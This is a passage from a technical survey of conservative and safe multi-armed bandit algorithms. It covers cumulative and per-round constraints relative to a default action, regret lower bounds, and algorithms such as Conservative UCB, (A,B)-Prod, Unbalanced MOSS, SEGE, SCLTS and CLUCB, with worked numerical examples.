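H ln n + HΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) × (a squared logarithm),

where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the inferior alternatives. The squared logarithm contains H, α, μ₀ and Δ₀ but not n, so the expected number of default plays stays bounded however long the learner continues.

This proof, too, starts from the last default play. If the learner had made m trials by then, the budget from the default plays was at most about

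(UCB's regret over m trials) + (bad luck in m rewards) − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m.

UCB's regret grows as ln m and bad luck as roughly √m, so the last term eventually outweighs both. This expression depends only on what had happened by round τ. Conservative UCB's bound includes ln n because its confidence intervals must hold over the whole horizon, with a failure probability that users normally set to 1/n.

With the constants in the proof, the bound for the running example allows about five billion default plays, so removing ln n from the penalty matters less than it may seem. The case for GenCB at realistic horizons therefore depends on simulations.

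### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on the five-arm problem used here, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point on their graphs. In one experiment, they fixed the horizon at 10,000 and varied the slack from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB's regret rose above plain UCB's as the slack approached zero. In the other, they fixed the slack at 0.1 and varied the horizon. Conservative UCB's average regret came close to plain UCB's at long horizons. Not knowing the default's mean made only a small difference.

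They also included Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore, one of the paper's authors. It lets the user set a different regret target for each arm, within limits that Lattimore derived. For the running example, their settings give targets of about 143 relative to the default and 280 relative to each alternative, up to constant factors. The first target is well within the loss of 500 relative to the default that the constraint allows by round 10,000.

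Unbalanced MOSS did very well on expected regret, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. It is designed to satisfy the constraint only at the horizon, and only on average, so it can explore heavily at the start. It also requires the default's mean in advance. Zonlex's manager could not use it, although the lower bound applies to it as well. Comparing its regret with that of Conservative UCB gives some idea of how much regret the every-round requirement adds, at least on this one problem.

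In simulations by Garcelon and colleagues with rewards of 0 or 1, plain UCB's budget also became negative early on because it explored heavily. The algorithms that had to keep the budget non-negative in every round did so, but had higher regret.

Du and colleagues compared GenCB with UCB and Conservative UCB on larger problems, with 24, 72 or 144 alternatives whose means were evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2. The default's reward was 0.7, the slack was 5%, 10% or 15%, and they ran each algorithm 50 times. UCB again lost more than the constraint allows in the early rounds. GenCB's regret exceeded UCB's by an amount that stayed constant as the runs continued, and it was much lower than Conservative UCB's because GenCB played the default less often. But the two conservative algorithms satisfied different constraints, and part of GenCB's advantage comes from being allowed to explore more after rewards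 that are high by chance.

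## Can a learner risk almost nothing against the default and still find the best arm?

The cumulative constraint lets the learner's loss relative to the default grow with time. A more cautious company might want to limit that loss to a fixed total, such as 2, however long the learner runs, while regret to the best arm still grows only as √n. An algorithm can almost achieve this with full information, but none can under bandit feedback with noisy rewards if the default is a single arm.

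### A small stake on a learning algorithm

With full information, a learner can see how well a learning algorithm would have done without following its choices. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, build on this with a method called (A,B)-Prod. B can be the default arm, and A can be any algorithm with low regret to the best arm, such as Hedge. With rewards in place of the paper's losses, the method is:

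1. Give A a starting weight of η and the default a weight of 1 − η, where η is a small number.
2. In each round, follow A with probability s, which is A's share of the total weight. Otherwise, play the default.
3. After the round, let d be A's reward minus the default's. Multiply A's weight by 1 + ηd and leave the default's weight unchanged.

For 10,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.015, so the learner starts by following A only 1.5% of the time. If A does worse than the default, its weight shrinks and the learner follows it even less.

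The proof that the learner cannot lose much tracks the total weight W, which starts at 1. Each round multiplies W by 1 + ηsd, and sd is the learner's expected gain on the default in that round. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the logarithm of W after n rounds is at most η times the learner's expected lead over the default. But W always includes the default's fixed weight, so it cannot fall below 1 − η. Hence

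lead over the default ≥ ln(1 − η)/η.

At η = 0.015 the right-hand side is −1.01, and for any η up to ½ it is at least −2 ln 2, or about −1.39. The learner therefore risks little more than the largest reward possible in one round, however long it runs.

W is also at least as large as A's own weight, which gives a bound on regret to the best arm. A's weight after n rounds is η times the product of all the factors 1 + ηd. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x², which holds for x ≥ −½, shows that the learner finishes behind A by at most

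ηn + ln(1/η)/η.

For 10,000 rounds this is about 430. Hedge with the falling learning rate described earlier finishes at most 127 behind the best of five arms, so the learner's regret to the best arm is below 560. In general the extra regret is at most 2√(n ln n), about √(ln n) times the usual rate.

In the running example, most of this regret builds up before Hedge's weight catches up with the default's. Once Hedge has settled on arm 1, it gains 0.1 a round on the default, and its weight grows by about 0.15% a round and takes roughly 2,800 rounds to catch up.

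Hedge cannot replace Prod in this construction. If A beats the default by 1 in one round and loses by 1 in the next, Hedge follows A slightly more in the second round, so it loses a little on every such pair, and there may be n/2 pairs. Prod multiplies A's weight by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η² over the pair, so an algorithm that alternates between gains and losses without getting ahead gradually loses weight. Sani and colleagues point out that any method based only on the running difference between A and the default has additional regret of order √n.

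### Other results with full information

(A,B)-Prod extends an algorithm from *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008). Even-Dar and colleagues were concerned that standard algorithms may do worse than picking an arm at random. They compare their algorithm with a fixed mixture of the arms, such as the average of all of them. Kapralov and Panigrahy later tightened their bounds. Sani and colleagues allow the comparator to be any strategy, including one that learns, so a company could use (A,B)-Prod to protect the results of an adaptive system it already has.

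An earlier approach gives each arm i a prior weight ρᵢ, with weights that sum to 1. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, credits it to Hutter and Poland, whose 2005 paper bounds regret relative to arm i by a multiple of √(n ln(1/ρᵢ)), where n is the number of rounds. Suppose the default gets a weight of 1 − 1/n and four alternatives split the rest equally. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the formula gives 1 for the default and about 330 for each alternative, compared with 127 for every arm under equal weights.

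In *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, Koolen (2013) asks which combinations of regret are possible. A combination is on the Pareto frontier if no algorithm can lower the regret relative to one arm without raising it relative to another. He studies forecasts scored by absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Lattimore reports that Koolen found the exact frontier for two arms.

The protection works only for a comparator chosen in advance. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) shows that (A,B)-Prod can still have regret of order √n if the user gives the large starting weight to the wrong strategy. This limit doesn't matter when the goal is to protect a known default. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) applies the method to a bidder in repeated auctions, with "always bid zero" as the default. The bidder's regret grows at about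 √n, and a seller who tries to exploit the bidder's learning rule can gain only a constant amount.

### Why bandit feedback changes the answer

(A,B)-Prod requires the rewards that both A and the default would have earned in every round. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only one of these rewards, and at first it is nearly always the default's.

Lattimore proves that if an algorithm's worst-case regret to one arm, such as the default, is B, then its worst-case regret to some other arm is at least of order nK/B. Here n is the number of rounds, K is the number of other arms, and the worst case is over all possible sets of mean rewards.

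The reason is easiest to see with one alternative. If it is worse than the default by ε a round, the learner can play it only about B/ε times before losing B. But because rewards are noisy, the learner needs about 1/ε² plays to tell whether the alternative is better or worse by ε. When ε is below 1/B, the learner reaches its loss limit before it has enough data. It may then miss an advantage of almost 1/B a round, which adds up to almost n/B over n rounds.

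With K alternatives, the learner must test all of them within the same permitted loss. At least one gets no more than B/(Kε) plays, so the learner can miss an advantage of up to K/B and incur total regret of up to nK/B.

With n = 10,000 and K = 4, a learner that may lose 200 relative to the default can miss advantages of up to 0.02 a round, so its regret to another arm may reach 200. The permitted loss and the regret both match the usual √(Kn). Cutting the permitted loss to 20 leaves about 25 plays for each alternative. The learner can then miss an advantage of 0.2 a round, which raises its regret to another arm to about 2,000. If the permitted loss is only 4, the learner can miss even the largest possible advantage, 1 a round.

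These figures are only orders of magnitude. For a permitted loss of 20, Lattimore's published proof gives a lower bound of just 250 on the regret to some other arm. One step omits a square, and correcting it lowers the bound to 125. The correction doesn't change the growth rate, so any constant limit on regret to the default still forces regret to the other arms to grow linearly with n.

The argument depends on the rewards being noisy. If each arm's reward never changed, the learner could try each alternative once, losing at most K in total, and then play the best arm for the rest of the run.

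### Choosing a point on the frontier

Lattimore also describes which combinations of regret are possible under bandit feedback. Let Bᵢ be the target for regret to arm i. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can meet all the targets exactly when, for every arm i,

Bᵢ ≥ the sum of n/Bⱼ over all the other arms j,

or Bᵢ ≥ n if that sum is larger than n. Equal targets of √(Kn) just satisfy this condition, as do targets of 20 for the default and 2,000 for each of four alternatives.

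A company that suspects one alternative is better than the rest can set unequal targets. If the default's target stays at 20, the alternatives' targets could be about 1,040, 2,080, 3,120 and 4,170. None could be below 500, because n/Bⱼ must not exceed 20 for any alternative.

Unbalanced MOSS, which Wu and colleagues included in their simulations, is Lattimore's algorithm for meeting such targets. In each round it plays the arm with the highest score. After m plays of arm i, the score is

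average reward + √((4/m) × ln⁺(n²/(Bᵢ²m))) − Bᵢ/n,

where ln⁺ means the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative. The middle term is an exploration bonus, as in UCB. The last term is a handicap that makes the algorithm slower to adopt an arm with a high target.

With targets of 20 and 2,000, each alternative's handicap is 0.2, while the default's is 0.002. After 25 plays, an alternative's bonus disappears, and the algorithm will choose it over the default only if its average is at least about 0.2 higher. In the running example, arm 1 is better by only 0.1, so the learner will usually go back to the default and lose about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

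Lattimore's proof allows each regret to be up to 252 times its target, which guarantees nothing at this horizon. His simulations give a better idea of the trade-off. In one, he ran two arms for 5,000 rounds with regret targets of about 17 and 292, averaging roughly 10,000 runs for each point. Unbalanced MOSS did much better than ordinary MOSS when the favoured arm was the best, and much worse when it was not. In another, with ten arms ranked in order of preference, the unbalanced algorithm did better only when the best arm was one of the first two.

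The handicap matters less on a fixed problem with a long horizon. Lattimore's UCB version of the algorithm adds a factor of √(ln n) to the worst-case bound, but its regret on a fixed problem eventually grows only as ln n if the targets grow clearly more slowly than n. A constant target for the default breaks that condition because it forces the other targets to be of order n.

For adversarial rewards, Lattimore biases Exp3 by giving the favoured arm a large starting weight. Regret relative to the other arms is then at most of order nK/B times a logarithmic factor. He does not know whether this bound or the lower bound is tight.

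The same trade-off occurs in a problem with no default arm. *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies learners that also observe variables linking their actions to the reward. These variables can make learning much faster, but only if the environment has a helpful causal structure. The paper finds that a learner's regret in helpful environments multiplied by its regret in arbitrary ones must be at least the number of actions times n, up to logarithmic factors.

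### Why the cumulative constraint costs so little

Lattimore calls his result "elegant, but disappointing", while Wu and colleagues show that a learner can satisfy the cumulative constraint at modest cost. The two results agree because the constraint permits a much larger loss. By the horizon, the learner may be αμ₀n behind the default. Substituting this for B gives

nK/B = nK/(αμ₀n) = K/(αμ₀).

The horizon cancels, leaving the same term as in the 2016 lower bound for conservative bandits. The table compares three limits on the loss relative to the default, for a problem with four other arms and a default mean of 0.5. It omits constants.

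| Limit on the loss | B at 10,000 rounds | nK/B | B at 1,000,000 rounds | nK/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| √(Kn) | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% slack | 500 | 80 | 50,000 | 80 |

With a slack of 10%, the ordinary regret from learning, √(Kn), is larger than nK/B at both horizons. The limit on losses becomes the main source of regret only when B is below √(Kn), which means a slack below 4% at 10,000 rounds and below 0.4% at a million.

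So a company that wants the learner to find small improvements has to let the permitted loss B grow with the number of rounds n, though B can grow more slowly than n. If B grows as the cube root of n, regret against the other arms grows as n^(2/3), so the average regret per round still falls.

### A default that already plays every arm

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) considers a default policy that plays every arm with probability at least δ. It proves that a learner can then keep its expected regret to the default policy below 1, even with adversarial rewards and bandit feedback. The learner's regret to the best arm is of order √n/δ, up to logarithmic factors.

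Their motivation comes from games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability ⅓ breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A standard learning algorithm would exploit that opponent, but could lose on the order of √n against a better one. Müller and colleagues wanted an algorithm that exploits a weak opponent while risking only a constant amount.

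Lattimore's bound does not apply to such a default, because a learner that follows it has no regret relative to it and still collects data on every arm. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, each arm gets about 500 plays, enough to detect advantages down to about 1/√500, or 0.045 a round. A learner that misses a smaller advantage in every round loses at most about 450 in total. In general, this reasoning gives a regret of √(n/δ) over n rounds, and Müller and colleagues prove a lower bound of that order. For stochastic rewards, their algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors at long horizons. For adversarial rewards, their upper bound is larger by a factor of √(1/δ).

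Their adversarial algorithm adapts Phased Aggression, a full-information method by Even-Dar and colleagues. It mixes the default policy with a learning algorithm related to Exp3:

1. In each round, follow the learning algorithm with probability q and the default policy otherwise. At the start q = 1/R, where R is an upper bound on the learning algorithm's regret.
2. Estimate every arm's loss from the arm played, dividing by the probability of playing it.
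3. If the best arm's estimated lead over the default policy since the phase began exceeds 2R, start a new phase. Double q and restart the learning algorithm.
4. Once q reaches 1, run Exp3 alone.

During a phase, the learner can fall behind the default policy by at most qR, because it follows the learning algorithm only with probability q. When a phase ends, the best arm is more than 2R ahead of the default policy, and the learning algorithm is at most R behind the best arm. The learning algorithm is therefore at least R ahead of the default policy, and the learner is at least qR ahead.

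Since q doubles each time, qR takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After three completed phases the learner has a lead of at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the fourth phase can lose at most 8, so the net estimated loss is never more than 1. The estimates are right only on average, so the learner can lose more than 1 in a single run.

Until the last phase, the default policy has at least half the weight, so the learner plays every arm with probability at least δ/2, and no estimate exceeds 2/δ. If the default were a single arm, the learner might play some alternatives so rarely that one observation would produce a very large estimate.

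The constants make the algorithm very cautious. For five arms, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, R is about 3,600, so the first phase ends only if the best arm's total reward exceeds the default policy's by about 7,200. Suppose the default policy in the running example plays arm 0 in 80% of rounds and each alternative in 5%. Its mean reward is 0.49, and arm 1's total reward is only 1,100 higher after 10,000 rounds. The learner would therefore follow the default policy almost all the time. Even the first phase would end only if the horizon exceeded 400,000 rounds.

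Müller and colleagues' experiments look more favourable. They used Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, and repeated each 1,000-round match five times. They let their algorithm choose only among the actions that the safe strategy uses, which excludes some of those available. The algorithm did not lose money to either the safe strategy or a standard learning algorithm. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the safe strategy won nothing. Their algorithm also won little at first, but then exploited the opponent almost as well as possible. The standard learning algorithm lost money before it started winning.

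The weak opponents in these tests, such as the one who always bluffed, played fixed strategies. A better opponent could return to safe play once the algorithm began to exploit its mistakes, and Müller and colleagues leave open how much an algorithm can win against such an opponent.

The result is directly useful to a company that already shows its visitors several pages at random, but Zonlex shows only one. If it adopted the 80% mixture above as its default policy, it would lose 0.01 a round relative to its current page, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. If the alternatives earned nothing, it would lose 0.1 a round. To keep the total loss constant as the horizon n grows, δ would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n. That would make √(n/δ) of order n, so regret to the best arm would again be linear, as Lattimore's bound requires.

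## Must every round be safe, or only the running total?

The cumulative constraint allows a learner to offset later poor rounds with an early lead. In the running example, 1,000 rounds at a mean reward of 0.6 build a budget of 150, so the learner could then earn nothing for 333 rounds in a row.

A company can cover those rounds if it has kept the earlier surplus. But if each round is a hospital patient and each reward is a cure, 333 people would stay ill, however well the previous 1,000 did.

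An ordinary learner could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose the hospital adds a new treatment after those 1,000 rounds, and it cures nobody. With the confidence radius used earlier and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the UCB rule would give it to about 35 patients in a row before returning to the treatment with the 60% cure rate, and the cumulative constraint would permit all 35 uses.

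A stage-wise constraint prevents this by requiring the expected reward of every round to stay near the default's. But the learner then can't offset the possible loss from trying an unknown arm by playing the default beforehand, as it can under the cumulative constraint.

### A fixed cutback or a fraction

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, set a threshold b that lies a fixed amount below the default's mean reward. In each round t, the learner's choice must satisfy

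P(mean reward of the chosen arm ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δₜ,

where δₜ is the risk of an unsafe choice that the learner accepts in that round. They call the difference between the default's mean and b an exploration budget, but unlike the budget in the cumulative constraint, it doesn't carry over to the next round.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use a fraction instead:

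mean reward of the chosen arm ≥ (1 − α) × (default's mean reward in round t).

For a default with a mean of 0.5, a fixed cutback of 0.05 and a slack of 10% both give a threshold of 0.45. The two forms differ when the default's reward varies. If the default earns 0.5 in one round and 0.2 in the next, the 10% slack permits losses of 0.05 and then 0.02, while the fixed cutback permits a loss of 0.05 both times. A fixed cutback also doesn't depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, so it still makes sense when the default's mean is zero or negative.

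A learner that meets the stage-wise constraint also meets the cumulative one, because if every round's mean is at least 0.45, so is the average over any number of rounds. The learner meets both constraints in every round with probability at least 1 − δ if the risks δₜ add up to at most δ. In their simulation, Khezeli and Bitar use δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²), which adds up to exactly δ over infinitely many rounds. With δ = 0.1, the risk is 6% in round 1 and 0.06% in round 10.

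The per-round and running-total constraints both apply to mean rewards, so neither guarantees the outcome for an individual patient in a clinical trial. A drug with nearly the same cure rate as the default can still fail in a patient whom the default would have cured. Moradipari and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that experimentation under their constraint does no harm to any single patient.

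### Why unrelated arms stay untried

In the running example, arms 0 and 1 meet the threshold of 0.45 and the three poor arms don't, but the learner does not know this. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, point out that playing the default reveals nothing about the other arms. The learner can only judge another arm by playing it, which may break the constraint. (They study a cap on a separate cost, but the same argument applies to a minimum reward.) The learner must therefore play the default in every round. Over 10,000 rounds its regret is 1,000, compared with about 530 for Conservative UCB in the simplified calculation.

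Pacchiano and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint, which averages over the learner's random choice in each round. A learner that plays the default with probability 90% and an untried arm with probability 10% has an expected reward of at least 0.45, even if the untried arm earns nothing. Once it knows that arm 1 earns 0.6, it can play arm 1 in place of the default and raise the untried arms' share to 25%.

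Randomizing gives every patient who arrives in the same round the same small chance of getting the untested drug. This may be fairer than picking every tenth patient, but whoever gets the drug bears the whole risk.

The regret bound for this weaker version is of order

(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) × √(Kn),

where r₀ and c₀ are the default's mean reward and cost, τ is the cap on cost and K is the number of arms. If cost simply means 1 minus the reward, the running example has r₀ = c₀ = 0.5 and τ = 0.55, so the first factor is 10. For five arms and 10,000 rounds the formula gives about 2,200, which is worse than always playing the default. At a million rounds it gives 22,000, while always playing the default loses 100,000. Under the cumulative constraint, Conservative UCB's bound has a separate term for safety that hardly grows with the horizon. In this bound, a tight limit multiplies the main term.

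### Small changes to the default

The learner can explore safely in every round if its actions are related, so that playing one gives information about others. In a linear bandit, an action is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and its mean reward is

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

The learner doesn't know the weights θ, but they are the same for every action. Khezeli and Bitar give the example of a mixture of treatments, where each weight measures how effective one treatment is.

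The learner can now change the default action x₀ slightly in a random direction. Let ζ be a random vector of length 1 that averages zero, and let ρ be a small number. The learner plays

(1 − ρ)x₀ + ρζ.

If the learner knows that θ has length at most S, then θ·ζ is at least −S, and the mean reward of this action is at least (1 − ρ)μ₀ − ρS. This meets the fractional constraint whenever

ρ ≤ αμ₀/(μ₀ + S).

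The guarantee needs no data, so it holds from the first round.

In one of Moradipari and colleagues' simulations, the default action is (0.6, 0.5) and the true weights are (0.5, 0.4), so the default's mean reward is 0.5. The slack is 20%, so the threshold is 0.4. With S = 1, ρ can be as large as 0.067. The changed action then has a mean reward between 0.42 and 0.51, depending on the direction.

These plays are informative because the reward depends on the direction. If the learner tries ζ and later −ζ, the two mean rewards differ by 2ρ(θ·ζ), so averaging over many such pairs gives an estimate of θ·ζ. But scaling the change by ρ shrinks this difference without shrinking the noise, so the learner needs 1/ρ² times as many plays for the same precision. That is 225 times as many in this example, and 900 times as many at a slack of 10%.

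The method also assumes that the reward is linear, that the limit S is correct, and that the learner can make small changes. If two drugs interact, the reward isn't linear in their doses, and a small change could do more harm than the formula allows. Zonlex can adjust a price slightly, but it can't show a visitor 93% of one page and 7% of another. Showing the second page to 7% of visitors would be the same as the lottery described earlier.

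### From small changes to better actions

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), uses this idea to move away from the default in steps. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates θ from all past rewards by a form of least squares and finds the greedy action, which would be the best one if the estimate were exact.
2. It plays the greedy action if the lower end of that action's confidence interval is at least b and there are enough data about every direction.
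3. Otherwise, it mixes a safe action with a small share of a random one and plays the result.

The safe action in step 3 is the default at first. Once the lower end of another action's interval reaches the default's known mean, SEGE explores around the action with the highest lower end. Later explorations therefore start from a better action and lose less reward.

In step 2, SEGE has "enough data" when its information about the least-explored direction is at least a constant times √t. This threshold keeps growing, so SEGE never stops exploring. With the settings in Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, meeting the threshold takes up to about 2,000 exploratory plays in the first 10,000 rounds and 20,000 in the first million.

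Khezeli and Bitar prove that the expected regret grows no faster than √n log n. The exploratory plays contribute order √n, since there are about √n of them and each adds at most a constant amount of regret. For the greedy plays, the proof requires the set of actions to be an ellipsoid. Because an ellipsoid's boundary is curved, a small estimation error reduces the expected reward by only about the square of that error. By round t, the algorithm has about √t units of information, so the squared error is about (log t)/√t. Summing this over n rounds gives √n log n.

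Khezeli and Bitar simulated SEGE alongside CLUCB, which Kazerouni and colleagues designed for the cumulative constraint. Actions were two-dimensional, the default had a mean reward of 2.24, and the best action earned 2.4. The per-round safety threshold was 20% below the default's mean reward. SEGE stayed above the threshold in every round of all 250 runs, while CLUCB fell below it early on, as its own constraint permits. But SEGE's regret initially rose faster because it had to stay near the default for longer.

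Khezeli and Bitar hope that a per-round guarantee will make bandit algorithms more acceptable in medicine. They quote a 2015 review which found that, although clinical trials had long been the standard motivation for bandits, no trial had yet used one.

### Fewer plays near the default

Moradipari and colleagues reduce the number of cautious plays from order √n to order log n. Their main algorithm, SCLTS, lists the actions whose lowest plausible reward meets the threshold, then chooses from that list using Thompson sampling on the weights. If the list is empty, or there is too little data about some direction, it plays the default action with a small random change.

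SCLTS needs these changes only until the best action is sure to be on the list. The best action's mean exceeds the threshold by Δ₀ + αμ₀, the default's gap plus the permitted loss. In the example with weights (0.5, 0.4), available actions have length at most 1, so the best one earns 0.64 and the margin is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24. The best action passes the test once the confidence radius is less than half this margin. That requires information of order log t about each direction, and each changed default play adds a constant amount on average. Thompson sampling does the rest of the exploring, so SCLTS doesn't need SEGE's growing quota.

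The overall regret is of order √n (log n)^(3/2) for SCLTS and √n log n for a version based on UCB. Neither grows more slowly than SEGE's. The improvements over SEGE are that the learner stays near the default less often and the proof covers any bounded convex set of actions instead of only ellipsoids.

Halving the slack roughly quadruples the bound on the number of cautious plays if the default is known to be clearly inferior, and can multiply it by 16 if the default might be the best action.

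In simulations averaged over 100 runs, SCLTS had lower regret when the slack was larger, and its expected reward stayed above the threshold. SEGE's regret varied much more between problems and rose faster at first. However, the simulations probably used a weaker test for enough data than the published SCLTS algorithm does. In the example above, the published test requires at least 69 units of information in every direction, and each changed default play adds only about 0.002 in the least-explored direction. SCLTS would therefore need more than 30,000 such plays, yet Moradipari and colleagues describe rewards rising in a plot of the first 3,000 rounds.

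If the learner doesn't know the default's mean, Moradipari and colleagues compare an action's lowest plausible reward with the default's highest. This raises the main term of their bound on cautious plays by a factor of (2 − α)², which is about 3.2 when the slack α is 20%. The comparison counts the same uncertainty twice, the problem Cheng describes for the cumulative constraint.

### Harm other than lost reward

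A drug may relieve a symptom and still have unacceptable side effects. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore give each action a cost as well as a reward, and require the mean cost to stay below a cap in every round. The action with the highest reward may then be unsafe, whereas under a minimum-reward rule it is always safe because it earns at least as much as the default. The best permitted action may also have a mean cost right at the cap, where the learner can't easily confirm that it is safe.

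Their algorithm approaches such an action along the line from the default. It requires that if an action is available, so is every mixture of it with the default, a property known as star-convexity. The algorithm assumes the highest plausible cost when it decides how far it may go, and very optimistic rewards when it decides which way. Its regret is of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√n,

up to logarithmic factors. For a default with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, the first factor is 3.5 if the cap is 0.5 and 11 if the cap is 0.35. A default close to the cap leaves little room for changes.

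### Safe for whom?

A constraint on every round can still average over people. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, a network of learners plays the same action in each round, each learner observes its own local reward, and the constraint applies to the network's average. Suppose there are 100 learners, the default earns 0.5 for each of them, and the average may fall up to 10% below the default. An action that earns 0.5 for 90 learners and nothing for the other ten averages 0.45, so the constraint permits it in every round, and the same ten could bear the loss each time.

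The paper's learners share their observations to reduce noise, and they start with small random changes to the default. In simulations with 100 learners and slacks from 10% to 40%, smaller slacks kept the learners near the default for longer and raised their regret.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) instead applies the constraint to each task separately. A task could be one group of users with its own weights θ. The tasks share a small number r of underlying factors, which each task combines in its own way. With 100 tasks and 100 features, learning each task separately means estimating 10,000 weights. If two factors explain all these weights, 200 numbers describe the factors and another 200 describe how the tasks combine them.

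Safe-AltGDmin divides the rounds into a few long phases. In the first phase, every task plays its default action with a small random change. The algorithm then estimates the factors from all the tasks' data and improves the estimate by alternately fitting each task's combination with the factors fixed and adjusting the factors with the combinations fixed. From the second phase on, each task plays its greedy action according to the latest estimate. For 10,000 rounds, the phases end at rounds 100, 1,000, about 3,160 and 10,000.

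Unlike SEGE and SCLTS, Safe-AltGDmin doesn't check a greedy action before playing it. Lin and Moothedath prove that these actions are safe with high probability if the earlier phases collected enough data. But the required amount depends on unspecified constants and on properties of the unknown weights, so a user can't easily tell whether 100 rounds were enough.

They give a regret of order √(rnJ) for J tasks with r factors and d features over n rounds, compared with Jd√n for learning each task separately. This treats the largest singular value of the matrix of all the tasks' weights, which also appears in their bound, as a constant. But they also assume that every task's weights have some minimum size, which forces the singular value to grow at least as fast as √(J/r). The bound is then at least of order J√n. With two factors, 100 tasks, 100 features and 10,000 rounds, this is 10,000, compared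 with about 1,400 for the order they give and a million for separate learning. It would still be 100 times better than separate learning, but regret would grow in proportion to the number of tasks, not more slowly as they claim.

The proof also has a more basic problem, which is that it treats the features of the best and the chosen actions as normal random draws with mean zero. Lin and Moothedath call this assumption restrictive after the first phase and leave removing it to future work. Taken literally, it would give even the best action an average reward of zero, no better than an action picked at random. The regret bound therefore does not yet cover a learner that chooses actions for their rewards.

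Their tests are more encouraging, though the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which makes the weights unusually easy to estimate. In simulations with 100 tasks, ten actions and the fifth-best action as the default, they compared Safe-AltGDmin with SCLTS run separately on each task and with two multi-task methods that have no safety constraint. Those two had lower regret but broke the constraint many times. Safe-AltGDmin and SCLTS consistently met it, and SCLTS had higher regret than Safe-AltGDmin.

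Lin and Moothedath also used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with five clusters of films as the tasks. Safe-AltGDmin had no violations and did better than the other methods. But Lin and Moothedath gave all five tasks the same weights when they constructed the rewards, so this experiment does not test how well the method works on tasks that are related but different.

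## Do the guarantees survive when circumstances change from round to round?

In most of the results so far, the default is a single arm with one mean reward. A real default is often a rule that picks different actions in different situations. A clothing shop's website might show coats to visitors from cold countries and sandals to everyone else. The context of a round is what the shop knows about the visitor before it chooses what to show.

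The learner could treat every kind of visitor as a separate bandit problem, but the cumulative constraint would make this very slow. With a slack of 10%, if its trials might all earn nothing, the learner is guaranteed only one trial in every ten rounds. At that rate, trying four alternatives once on each of 1,000 kinds of visitor would take 40,000 rounds, and a single trial of each gives very little information.

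### One set of weights for every visitor

Kazerouni and colleagues avoid this problem with the linear model described earlier, in which an action's mean reward is θ·φ. The d features in φ now describe an action together with the visitor who would see it. The available actions and their features may change in any way from round to round, but the weights θ stay the same, so what the learner finds out from one visitor helps it with the next.

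The constraint compares the learner's earnings with what the default would have earned from the same visitors, which Kazerouni and colleagues assume the company knows from its records. Those records don't reveal θ, because they cover only the actions the default takes.

The budget now grows unevenly. Suppose the default earns 0.5 a round from some visitors and 0.2 from others, and the slack is 10%. Nine default plays with the first kind of visitor build a budget of 0.45. If a trial might earn nothing, that is enough for one trial with another visitor of the first kind, which uses all 0.45, or two with visitors of the second kind, which use 0.18 each. The constraint is therefore most permissive about experiments on the people the default serves worst. In a hospital, these would be the patients for whom the standard treatment rarely works.

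### How CLUCB checks a choice

Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a confidence set, which contains every θ that fits the observed rewards reasonably well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ is in the set in every round. Each round goes as follows:

1. CLUCB finds the action with the highest mean reward under any θ in the set. This is the optimistic action.
2. It adds up the features of all the optimistic actions it has played so far and of the one it is considering. Then it finds the lowest total reward that any single θ in the set gives for this sum.
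3. It adds the default's known mean rewards for the rounds in which it played the default.
4. If the result is at least (1 − α) times what the default would have earned up to and including this round, it plays the optimistic action. Otherwise it plays the default's choice.

CLUCB's estimate is less pessimistic than Conservative UCB's because step 2 uses a single θ for all actions, while Conservative UCB adds up a separate lower end for each. Suppose θ₁ + θ₂ is known from the data to be 1, but either weight could be as low as 0.3. If the learner has played one action that earns θ₁ and one that earns θ₂, adding the separate lower ends gives a total of 0.6. But no θ in the set makes both weights low at once, so CLUCB estimates the total as 1.

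### The price of the check

CLUCB's regret is at most the regret of the ordinary linear UCB algorithm, which is of order d√n up to logarithms, plus the loss from default plays. To count the default plays, the proof looks at the last one, as the proof for Conservative UCB does. Let r be the lowest mean reward that the default has in any context and Δ its smallest gap. If the learner had made m optimistic plays by then, the failed check implies that

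αr × (number of default plays) ≤ cd√m × (a logarithm of m) − (Δ + αr)m,

where c depends on the noise and on how large θ can be. The last term eventually outweighs the first, so the right side has a maximum that does not depend on the horizon. Up to logarithms, the regret from default plays is therefore at most of order

d²Δₕ / (αr(αr + Δ)),

where Δₕ is the default's largest gap. (The published theorem misplaces one of these factors, but the proof gives the formula above.) CLUCB avoids the ln n in Conservative UCB's bound by letting the size of its confidence set depend on the number of observations instead of the horizon.

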